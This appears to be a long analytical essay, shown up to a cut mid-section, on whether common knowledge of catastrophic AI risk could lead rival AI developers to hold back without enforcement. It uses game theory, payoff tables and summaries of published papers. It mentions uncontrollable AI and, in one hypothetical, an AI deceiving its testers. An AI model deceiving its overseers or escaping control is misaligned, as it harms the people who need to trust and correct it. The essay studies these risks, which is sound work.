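# Can Shared Public Understanding of Catastrophic Risk Coordinate AI Developers Without Enforcement?

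## The proposal and the terms it needs

A handful of companies and states can build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete to build better ones. Some of the people leading that work warn that it could end in catastrophe, for instance if somebody built a system that people could no longer control. Governments usually try to restrain a dangerous competition by passing laws or signing treaties and punishing whoever breaks them, but critics often object that no authority could do this for AI everywhere in the world. Some people therefore hope that each developer might hold back voluntarily if all of them understood the danger and knew that the others did too.

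Whether that could work is a question partly about AI and partly about how people manage to act together when nobody is in charge, which philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied for decades. Here, a *developer* is a company or state able to build the most capable AI systems. *Racing* means developing capabilities as fast as possible despite the danger, and *restraint* means slowing or stopping dangerous development.

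### Two versions of the proposal

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also blogs about AI risks, argued in May 2023 that a shared understanding of the danger could stop developers from building an AI beyond human control. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent AI, that is, to make its goals match human values, and he thinks it unlikely that anybody will before somebody can build an uncontrollable one. He believes such an AI, if misaligned, would very likely destroy humanity's future, so the only option is not to build it. Some people reply that worldwide regulation is impossible and that the AI will therefore come anyway. He answers that people also coordinate without regulation, and that sometimes it is enough for everyone to know something and to know that the others know it.

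His first example is traffic lights. A driver stops at a red light partly for fear of a fine, but more because she knows that the other drivers have a green one and expect her to stop. He thinks most people would stop even without fines. Similarly, a hundred-dollar note has value only as long as people believe it does. His third example is nuclear deterrence. He believes the nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war mainly because each knows it would lose more from retaliation than it could gain by attacking. He grants that this peace is fragile, because each new nuclear state adds to the chance of an accident or of a ruler with nothing to lose, but every year without a war leaves more time to find something better.

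For AI, the leaders of the top companies would all have to believe that continuing the race will probably end with someone building a misaligned, uncontrollable system, and know that the others believe it too. They would first have to believe that stopping is possible. Von Wendt worries that talk of inevitability could be self-fulfilling, because a developer that thinks the technology is coming regardless will want to build it first. He calls this reasoning a fallacy because it makes no difference who builds the AI that destroys the world. He thinks the understanding he wants could spread through research that could show where to draw "red lines", experiments and accidents that serve as warnings, and public declarations by well-known experts.

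He sees grounds for hope because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, few people have the necessary technology, and most of those few seem at least partly aware of the risk. He also argues that restraint requires little sacrifice, since nobody has yet built an uncontrollable AI that they would have to give up. This is in tension with a barrier he lists, that an AI just short of uncontrollable could be enormously profitable. A developer that stays well short of that point forgoes those profits, and researchers do not know exactly where that point is.

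Von Wendt also concedes that, for the plan to succeed, the overlap between the people who want to build an uncontrollable AI and the people able to build one must be "precisely zero". Shared understanding can shrink the first group, but to keep the second small he turns back to regulation, such as tracking the specialised chips that AI needs and perhaps restricting access to computing power. So he doesn't claim that shared understanding could be enough on its own.

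Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made the case more bluntly three years later in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all say that AI poses a huge risk, yet all keep building it as though the race left them no choice. Grace asks what stops people so rich, clever and well connected, and whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if they talked and decided on one. China's leader would have to agree as well, but she doubts he is beyond reason or incentives. She expects people this capable could work out "the verification and policing details".

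Von Wendt wanted to spread an understanding that he thought was still missing, but Grace points to people who already profess it and are racing anyway. Readers who replied to *An easy coordination problem* offered several explanations. Some said that these leaders depend on investors who expect progress, and may lose their power if they stop. Others suggested that perhaps the leaders do not believe their own warnings. One reader thought the missing ingredient was fear. These replies dispute different parts of the argument, and a few terms from game theory help keep those parts separate.

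### Games and equilibria

A *game*, in the technical sense, is any situation in which the result of a person's choice depends on what others choose. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) is a married couple who lose each other in a department store. Each must decide where to look, and no place is a good choice unless the other goes there too. (Both love cappuccino, so they meet at the coffee bar.)

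An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone in a country driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the left by herself would endanger herself. Everyone driving on the left is another. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be much worse for everybody than others.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player has one choice that is best whatever the other does, but if both make that choice, both end up worse off than if neither had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each decides whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. If Rose gives hers to Bill, he does better by keeping his, because then he has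 two. If she keeps hers, he still does better by keeping his, because otherwise he has none. The same reasoning applies to Rose, so both keep their caps, although both would have preferred to swap. If AI development is like this, racing is each developer's best choice whatever its rivals do, even though all of them would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

A *coordination game* here is one in which each developer does best to show restraint if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a fable about two hunters. Together they can probably catch a stag. Either can probably catch a hare alone, but it is worth less. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Each should hunt the stag if confident that the other will, and the hare if not.

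The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in how they rank one pair of payoffs. Let R be a player's payoff when both cooperate, T its payoff when it defects and the other cooperates, P its payoff when both defect, and S its payoff when it cooperates and the other defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. In a stag hunt, R is greater than T, while R still exceeds P and S is still the lowest payoff. This change makes joint cooperation an equilibrium, though joint defection remains one too.

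How much shared understanding can do depends largely on which game developers are in. It can do little in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill and Rose each choose whether to keep a cap or give it to the other. Even if they discussed the choice and agreed on every detail, each would still do better by keeping the cap. In a coordination game, a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so information that changes expectations can change conduct.

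### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Suppose every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each thinks that nobody else knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *mutual knowledge*, which means only that everyone knows the fact. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

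Whether people have common knowledge of an event depends on how public it is. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) contrast two ways of witnessing an event. If residents of an apartment building each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the drapes, they have only private knowledge of it, however obvious the act. If a car crashes in front of two neighbours chatting in their garden, they have common knowledge of the crash.

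The extra layers can change what developers in a coordination game do. If developer A sees the danger but thinks its rival B does not, A expects B to race and so races too. Even after learning that B sees the danger, A may still race if it suspects that B thinks A has not noticed, because B would then expect a race and prepare for one. A private assurance on that point would settle this worry but leave a similar one a layer further up. A public announcement can settle the worries at every layer at once.

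People seem to respond to this difference. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), participants chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a possibly higher one, which they received only if the partner also chose to work together. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker broadcast the payoffs to both than when a messenger told both or when each found out separately. Von Wendt appeals to related work by some of the same psychologists, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). The experiments support his general point about publicity, but the 2014 participants were in a coordination game and had no reason to dispute the payoffs. Developers may be in a different game, and they do dispute how dangerous AI is.

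### What "without enforcement" means

*Enforcement* here means punishment or compulsion by a third party, such as a government or a treaty body. Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements, though the players may still cooperate if each has its own reasons to.

Two kinds of pressure remain when no third party punishes. A developer that races can damage its reputation, for instance with employees, customers or the public, and its rivals can respond by racing too. The second pressure can be powerful when the same players interact repeatedly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash described, in comments on a report published in 1952, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that game theorists now call GRIM. A player using it cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. If the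 game has no fixed end and the players care enough about later rounds, two players who both follow GRIM are in equilibrium and cooperate throughout. Such an arrangement is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party prefers to keep it while the others do.

The threat fails when there is no later round. The philosopher David Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who need each other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later sees that her neighbour will have no reason to help her once his own crop is in. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and both lose corn. If a developer could race to a decisive lead before anyone responded, its rivals would be in much the same position as a farmer who helps first.

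By this definition, a traffic fine is enforcement, but nuclear retaliation by the attacked country is not. Developers may also meet, make promises and inspect one another's work. Grace's "verification" fits within these limits if developers arrange it among themselves. Her "policing" fits only if it means that the other developers resume racing, so a body with powers to punish would not fit.

### The argument in five premises

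The hope that shared understanding will be enough depends on five largely separate claims, so someone could accept the first few and reject the rest.

1. **Danger makes restraint the best reply to restraint.** A developer confident that the others will hold back must do better by holding back too, which makes the situation a coordination game. One of the replies to *An easy coordination problem* suggests how this could be false: two companies might each prefer a 49% chance of taking over the world, with a 2% chance of destroying it, to a settlement that gives each of them half. (Section 2, *When danger makes restraint worth matching*.)

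2. **The danger can become common knowledge, or near enough.** Public warnings from the heads of the companies look like a good start. They are less useful if listeners suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch, as another reply proposes: investors may hear only that the product is powerful. (Section 3, *Common knowledge and how close to it people must come*, which also gives the formal definitions.)

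3. **Developers will then choose restraint rather than the race.** A coordination game has a bad equilibrium as well as a good one, and common knowledge of a danger is not yet common knowledge of what anyone will do about it. Von Wendt's drivers know the rule and also expect others to obey it. The leaders must be free to choose restraint, too, which is where the point about investors comes in. (Section 5, *Experiments on groups facing a shared disaster*, and section 6, *Social norms without a sanctioning authority*.)

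4. **Private beliefs and secrets will not unravel it.** Each developer has its own estimate of the danger and its own unpublished research, and can only guess at those of its rivals. (Section 4, *Public signals when each developer also has private doubts*; section 7, *Disagreement about how dangerous AI is*, which bears on the second premise as well; and section 8, *Hidden progress and the time it takes to notice a defection*.)

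5. **Those who would race anyway are too few or too weak to matter.** This is von Wendt's requirement of zero overlap in a slightly looser form. One reckless developer could do harm directly, and it could also give careful ones a reason to race. A company sure that a rival's AI would be misaligned might try to beat that rival even at a grave risk of misalignment in its own. (Section 9, *Developers who would race whatever the others do*.)

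Developers' conduct since 2023, including their 2026 statements about slowing down, is relevant to all five (section 10, *What AI developers did as warnings spread, 2023 to 2026*).

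## When danger makes restraint worth matching

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on AI safety seemed "fanciful". He argued that any government that understood the danger would also see that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind for good, and would be tempted to break out of the treaty. Hunter Ash, another writer who thinks nobody can stop the race, argues that a developer should hold back only if it puts the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%". If they are right, a developer sure of its rivals' restraint would race past them, and the first premise would be false. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher published online in 2026, quotes both men and disagrees with them.

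### A game with two developers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. If both restrain, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would reduce each developer's payoff by C. If both race, each can expect 5 from the race itself, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%. The table lists A's expected payoff first.

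| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | −0.1C, 10 − 0.1C |
| **A races** | 10 − 0.1C, −0.1C | 5 − 0.2C, 5 − 0.2C |

If A is sure that B will restrain itself, A gets 6 from restraint and 10 − 0.1C from racing, so restraint is better if C is more than 40. If A is sure that B will race, A gets −0.1C from restraint and 5 − 0.2C from racing. Restraint then gives up 5 but avoids adding 10 percentage points to the risk, so it is better only if C is more than 50.

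The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 40 and a coordination game when C is between 40 and 50. Above 50, restraint is each developer's best choice whatever the other does.

In the middle range, A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B restraining. Compared with racing, restraint leaves A better off by 0.1C − 4 if B restrains and worse off by 5 − 0.1C if B races. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing on average when p(0.1C − 4) ≥ (1 − p)(5 − 0.1C), which simplifies to p ≥ 5 − C/10. This minimum value of p is the *required confidence*, p\*.

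| C | Racing alone | Restraining alone | Both racing | Required confidence p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 | −3 | −1 | none is enough |
| 42 | 5.8 | −4.2 | −3.4 | 0.8 |
| 45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 48 | 5.2 | −4.8 | −4.6 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 4 | −6 | −7 | none is needed |

The numbers and the narrowness of the middle range are arbitrary, but the table shows why knowing that developers are in a coordination game isn't enough to tell whether they should race. At C = 42, a developer should race even if it thinks its rival is 75% likely to show restraint. At C = 48, it should show restraint even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

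Ash's 50% threshold is a special case. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, joint restraint leaves things as they are, while a lone racer either wins safely or loses control of its AI. Racing alone is then a bad bet if the chance of catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be exceeds the chance of winning safely multiplied by how good that would be. If catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, racing is a bad bet only when the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, anything above 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, anything above 1% is. The essay describes nine as conservative, since catastrophe would mean humans permanently losing control of their future and probably dying out.

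Ash also worries about what happens to the loser. The essay's author replies that this doesn't change the point at which the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma, which is correct, because a developer whose rival restrains won't lose to it. But it does raise the required confidence. If C = 45 in the table above and a developer that restrains alone gets −1 instead of 0, before its share of the catastrophe, the required confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Fear of losing can therefore keep a race going even when both sides would rather stop.

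It also matters whether racing alone is dangerous. If catastrophe threatened only when both developers raced, a lone racer would get 10 however large C was, and neither would want to match the other's restraint. A version of this problem arises in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people across the board.) The paper starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 from joint restraint, 4 from racing alone, 2 from a joint race and 0 from restraining alone. It then argues that a race is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lowers the payoff from a joint race to 1. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone racer still gets 4.

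Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to remove the incentive to race against a restrained rival by arguing that winning may be worth less than people expect. A small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. So they lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, which only ties it with the payoff from mutual restraint. A developer sure of its rival's restraint no longer gains by racing, but if it has any doubt, racing is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters, and they set aside the possibility that extinction would be far worse than domination by a rival. To make restraint strictly the best reply to restraint, they would need to count a harm like that against racing alone.

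### When a second racer adds no risk

A second racer may not make catastrophe more likely, for example if the danger comes entirely from whichever system is finished first. In the numerical game, the chance of catastrophe would then be 10% whether one or both developers raced, and if both raced, each would get 5 − 0.1C.

Restraint against a racing rival now gives −0.1C, and racing gives 5 − 0.1C. Racing is better by 5 at any value of C, because the developer can't reduce the risk by holding back. The payoffs against a restrained rival haven't changed, so joint restraint is still an equilibrium above C = 40. The required confidence in this version is 50/(C + 10), which keeps falling as the catastrophe gets worse but never reaches zero. It is about 0.91 at C = 45, 0.5 at C = 90 and 0.1 at C = 490.

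Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND describe essentially this situation in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated strategy. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c, and the reduction is the same if both accelerate.

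Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whatever the other country does. If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the game is a coordination game in which joint restraint and racing are both equilibria.

Suppose the first country gets 100 and the second gets 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. Acceleration is then worth an extra 20. The switch comes at c = 20. Above that, the required confidence is 20 divided by c, which is 80% at c = 25 and 50% at c = 40. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries' strategies could change if two racers were more dangerous than one. In the first version of the numerical game, this added danger is why restraint eventually becomes best whatever the other country does. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial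 General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also suggests that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Restraint is fairly mild in the model of Abraham and colleagues. Even if both countries choose the baseline strategy, one of them always develops AGI, so they are agreeing to a slower and safer race. An agreement to stop altogether would require a separate calculation, since nobody would collect the prize.

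### Tan's suicide region

The economist David Tan draws a much bleaker conclusion from similar payoffs. He argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised May 2026) that the size of a shared catastrophe does nothing to deter a race already under way. In his model, whoever deploys AGI first pays a cost I and, with probability π, gets an aligned AI worth V. Otherwise the AI is misaligned and both sides lose D. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect −(1 − π)D.

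The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is more than I. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". It is also why racing beats restraint by 5 against a racing rival in the second version of the numerical game.

Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, deploying it costs 9, and catastrophe costs each side 90. Leading is better than following if the AI is worth more than 10, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 20. Between 10 and 20, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the cost of catastrophe rises to 900, the lower boundary stays at 10 and the upper one moves to 110. In this example, a worse catastrophe makes more deployments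 irrational for the group without deterring any developer.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, one of von Wendt's examples. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so refraining looks better the more terrible nuclear war is. But a developer that refrains from deploying AGI is still exposed to its rival's AGI, so Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led people to change the payoffs. Von Wendt, by contrast, hoped that accidents would serve as warnings.

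Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race. A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to lead, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose, with the same costs, that it gives its own AI a 90% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 80%. Leading then means a deployment cost of 9 plus an expected loss of 9 from catastrophe, which equals the expected loss of 18 from following. The developer would therefore be indifferent between leading and following if the AI were worth nothing, and would prefer to lead if the AI had any positive value.

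But Tan compares only leading and following. He treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice", and says that Abraham and colleagues describe an earlier stage, before the race begins. In the first set of numbers, with equal trust in both developers and an AI worth 15, the leader can expect −4.5 and the follower −9. If each developer values an outcome where neither deploys at 0, a developer that knows its rival will wait does better by waiting too.

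Suppose a developer isn't sure what its rival will do. If it deploys, it will be first, and if it waits, its rival will also wait with probability q. Waiting gives it −9(1 − q) on average, which is better than the −4.5 from deploying if q is more than 0.5. With a catastrophe of 900, waiting is better if q is more than 0.05. So once there is a real chance that the rival will hold back, a larger catastrophe makes the case for restraint much stronger.

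Tan's algebra is correct, but it covers a narrower question than the first premise raises. He says that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. In a coordination game, though, a pause can work by changing only what each side expects the other to do. Tan allows that if a developer could reliably see that its rival was far from deployment, it could go back to weighing the catastrophe in the ordinary way. The section on hidden progress discusses whether it could see that in time.

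### A trust dilemma between states

Perhaps the most direct answer to people like Aschenbrenner is that their own reasons for racing make a race very dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue this in *The Manhattan Trap*, granting that the first state to build a superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival.

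However, a technology that could overpower a rival's army could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control. A rival that expected to be dominated would have reason to attack first. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overthrow its democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other did, which makes the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game.

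In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone cooperates. (The published table swaps the payoffs for the two cases where only one state cooperates, which would make cooperation best whatever the other did, but the text makes the intended order clear.) On these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman say that this threshold falls as the gap between joint cooperation and joint defection widens, so checks on compliance could be "far from perfect".

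One of their own examples is less encouraging. In the example, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival therefore builds, because that is the lower risk. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would too, rather than 80%.

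The example and the table differ mainly in how bad a race is. In the example, building the AI carries a 10% risk of disaster and otherwise leaves the state safe, so building is a fairly good option for a state that doesn't trust its rival. Katzke and Futerman's case that it is a poor option depends on the added risks of war and a domestic seizure of power. Their argument that a race would bring these risks is plausible for states that already believe in a decisive advantage, but it doesn't show how large the risks are, and their size determines how much confidence is enough.

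### When one developer is ahead

In the models so far, the two sides are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state start ahead. Each state either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth less, and a catastrophe harms both states by an amount C. The leading state is more likely to win, but either state improves its chances by racing while its rival pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

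They find four possible "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both states race, because catastrophe is not costly enough to outweigh the fear of losing.
- **Trust:** this is the coordination game, in which both pausing and both racing are equilibria.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues can be applied to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. They give Preemption when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and Safe Harmony above that. Pausing can be the best choice even if the other state races, because the paused state may still win, and its win would be safe.

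Suppose one state has a lead large enough that it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to about 38% by racing, which is worth the risk to it. The leader is still more likely to win, and does better by staying safe than by racing too. This is the Subversion world, where the first premise holds only for the leader, because only the leader would match the other state's restraint.

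The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one set of results, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as human extinction, while median forecasts of extinction were often around 5%. None of these figures measures the added risk from a state that races instead of pausing. If that risk is 5%, the boundary between Preemption and Trust for equal states moves from about 1.6 to 2.9. The assumption that a pause removes all the risk probably favours restraint even more, since any state patient enough could then win safely. Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a moratorium, though they expect it to grow as governments take the danger more seriously.

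### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Companies may face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Splitting the same total resources among more firms worsens the problem, because they devote more of those resources to speed.

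A firm may compete for something it expects to regret winning. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that other firms are racing and a catastrophe would affect this one anyway, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This resembles Tan's suicide region, which also appears in the second version of the numerical game. At C = 60, each developer gets −1 if both race, but a developer that restrains alone gets −6.

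Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what firms could do. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. That supports the first premise, at least for partial restraint. But a public statement of good intentions may not be enough to make the commitment credible.

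*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, shows that a large enough advantage from racing can keep danger from making restraint worth matching. In its model, each player chooses how much to restrain its technology, and the least restrained player determines the risk for everyone. If all the others are as reckless as possible, a careful player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium. Safer equilibria can also exist, but they disappear if a small technological edge is nearly certain to decide the contest, even when every player values winning far less than it fears catastrophe. Any player could then relax its restraint slightly and almost certainly win while adding very little risk.

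In the numerical game, a developer can't race just a little, because one that races alone always brings the full 10% risk. Real developers can move a little faster or test a little less, so any agreement between them would have to deal with small breaches that each seem harmless.

The two models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In Polborn's, competitors can be most reckless when there are only two, because a small edge is less likely to change who wins when there are more. In the 2026 model, more firms mean more risk, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. So it isn't obvious that restraint would be easier among fewer developers.

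### Whose loss counts

The first premise holds only if the risk a developer creates by racing alone, multiplied by what it would itself lose in a catastrophe, exceeds what it gains by racing while the others hold back. Each model meets this condition only under further assumptions. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the shared harm from acceleration must outweigh the value of a better chance at the prize. In Katzke and Futerman's, states must put survival first, and a race must itself seriously threaten their survival. In Roussel and colleagues', the catastrophe must be bad enough to deter the laggard as well as the leader, and a pause must make development much safer. In Tan's, there must be a real chance that the rival will wait, and in Polborn's, a slightly looser approach must not give a decisive advantage.

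These calculations count only the developer's own loss. Suppose that in a catastrophe each developer would lose 30 and the rest of the world would lose 3,000. In the numerical game, C is still 30, so both developers race. Each gets −1 instead of the 6 that joint restraint would have given them, and the 3,000 doesn't affect their decision unless they care about other people.

Extinction is a partial exception because no developer could leave others to bear it, so arguments for a coordination game are strongest when they concern extinction or permanent loss of control. In lesser disasters, such as a failure of critical infrastructure, a developer may suffer only a small part of the harm. Abraham and colleagues note that one country might also be better than another at shifting the harm elsewhere, so the two would be playing different games.

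Even a developer that counts its own loss in full can act too soon from the group's point of view. Tan calculates that, in a winner-takes-all race between two developers, each would need to face an additional private penalty of twice D to wait as long as would be best for both. Because nobody could collect the penalty after an existential catastrophe, he proposes that a regulator make the developer set the money aside in advance, beyond its reach. This would be enforcement, and Tan admits that no developer could afford the full amount. His other remedy is to split the prize equally, which removes the advantage of leading. Developers might conceivably agree to that among themselves, though they would have to trust one another to pay.

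The people who decide may also have different stakes from the organisations they run. Roussel and colleagues point out that a governing party, which has elections to win, may neglect the country's long-term interest. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed that would see joint restraint as a personal loss, perhaps a fatal one, and would need a much higher chance of catastrophe before agreeing to wait.

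## Common knowledge and how close to it people must come

When the loss C from a catastrophe is between 40 and 50 in the numerical game, a developer should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Von Wendt hopes that common knowledge of the danger would give developers that confidence. But nobody can think infinitely many thoughts about what other people know, so it matters what common knowledge consists of and whether something weaker would be enough.

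### What makes knowledge common

A danger can be widely known without being common knowledge. If every developer has privately read the same alarming report, the danger is only mutual knowledge. Finding out that the others have read it too adds just one more level, and no finite number of levels amounts to common knowledge. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) points out that there is always room for one more level, which may change who knows what.

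The philosopher David Lewis explained in his book *Convention* (1969) how a single event could generate all the levels at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, a fact is common knowledge if some event, such as an announcement in a crowded room, meets three conditions:

1. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement happened.
2. The announcement gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it happened.
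3. The announcement gives everyone reason to believe the fact.

People must also know that they share the same standards of reasoning and the same background information. Each person can then work out what the others will conclude, what they will expect her to conclude, and so on indefinitely. Lewis requires only that people have reasons for these beliefs, not that they actually form them all.

Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" "unfortunate", because what people believe in this way might not be knowledge or even true, so a false alarm could be common knowledge in his sense. The condition about shared standards is a more serious obstacle for AI developers. Suppose they all watch a demonstration in which an AI deceives its testers. If some see a sign of coming catastrophe and others see a bug that somebody will fix, they have common knowledge of the demonstration but not of the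 danger.

The economist Robert Aumann gave a different definition in 1976, based on what people can't rule out. Start with the actual situation and add every situation that somebody can't tell apart from it. Then add every situation that somebody couldn't tell apart from one of those, and keep going until there are no more to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in all of them. (Aumann used this definition to prove a theorem about disagreement, which a later section discusses.)

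In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Cathy, Mark and Jennifer are at a barbecue, and Cathy and Mark have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but each can see at least one messy face. Cathy can't rule out that her face is clean. If it were, Mark would see only clean faces and couldn't rule out that everyone was clean. These two steps lead from the actual situation to one in which nobody is messy, so it isn't common knowledge that somebody is.

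Then the cook announces that at least one person is messy, which all three already know, and says he will keep ringing a bell until all the messy people have wiped their faces. When nobody moves at the first ring, Cathy realises that Mark must have seen another messy face, which can only be hers. Mark reasons the same way about his own face, and both reach for a napkin at the second ring.

### Why it matters who can hear whom

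The political scientist Michael Chwe developed this idea in *Rational Ritual* (2001). *Beyond unison*, a 2026 paper on making music together, summarises his claim that public rituals generate common knowledge, which can solve coordination problems that private information can't, however accurate. People standing in a circle, for example, can all see one another, and can see that everyone else can too. De Freitas and colleagues cite Chwe on advertising. Viewers of a prominent advertisement for a new technical standard can infer that many others have seen it, which is useful because the standard is worth adopting only if others adopt it.

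Chwe also built a model of revolts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Each person joins the revolt only if enough others do, and knows how willing someone is only if that person talks to them. Suppose three people would each join if at least one other person did. If the first two talk to each other, both join. A third who hears only from the second stays at home because, for all she knows, the first would never join, in which case the second wouldn't either. If the first talks to her as well, she joins.

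But if the first two talk only to the third and not to each other, nobody joins. The third person knows that all three are willing, but she also knows that the other two don't know this about each other. A government official who collected private assurances from rival AI companies could likewise know that they were all willing to stop, and the companies could still keep racing.

Chwe's model describes who needs to know what for a revolt to be possible. When everyone joining and everyone staying at home are both equilibria, it assumes that people join. The corresponding assumption for AI developers, that they will coordinate when coordination is possible, is the third premise, and it needs its own evidence.

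### The electronic mail game

Developers might instead try to build common knowledge by exchanging private messages. An old puzzle about two generals suggests that this is harder than it looks. The generals camp on separate hills and will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, who may get lost or captured. Morris and Shin (1996) explain in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that when messages are unreliable, no system for exchanging them can let the generals sometimes attack together and also guarantee that neither ever attacks alone.

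Generals might accept a small risk rather than require a guarantee. However, Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that even players who accept risks can fail to coordinate, no matter how many messages they exchange. The same can happen in the numerical game.

Suppose C is equally likely to be 35 or 45, and only developer A finds out which, perhaps from its own safety tests. If C is 45, A's computer automatically emails B. B's computer automatically confirms any message it receives, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent, then chooses between restraint and racing.

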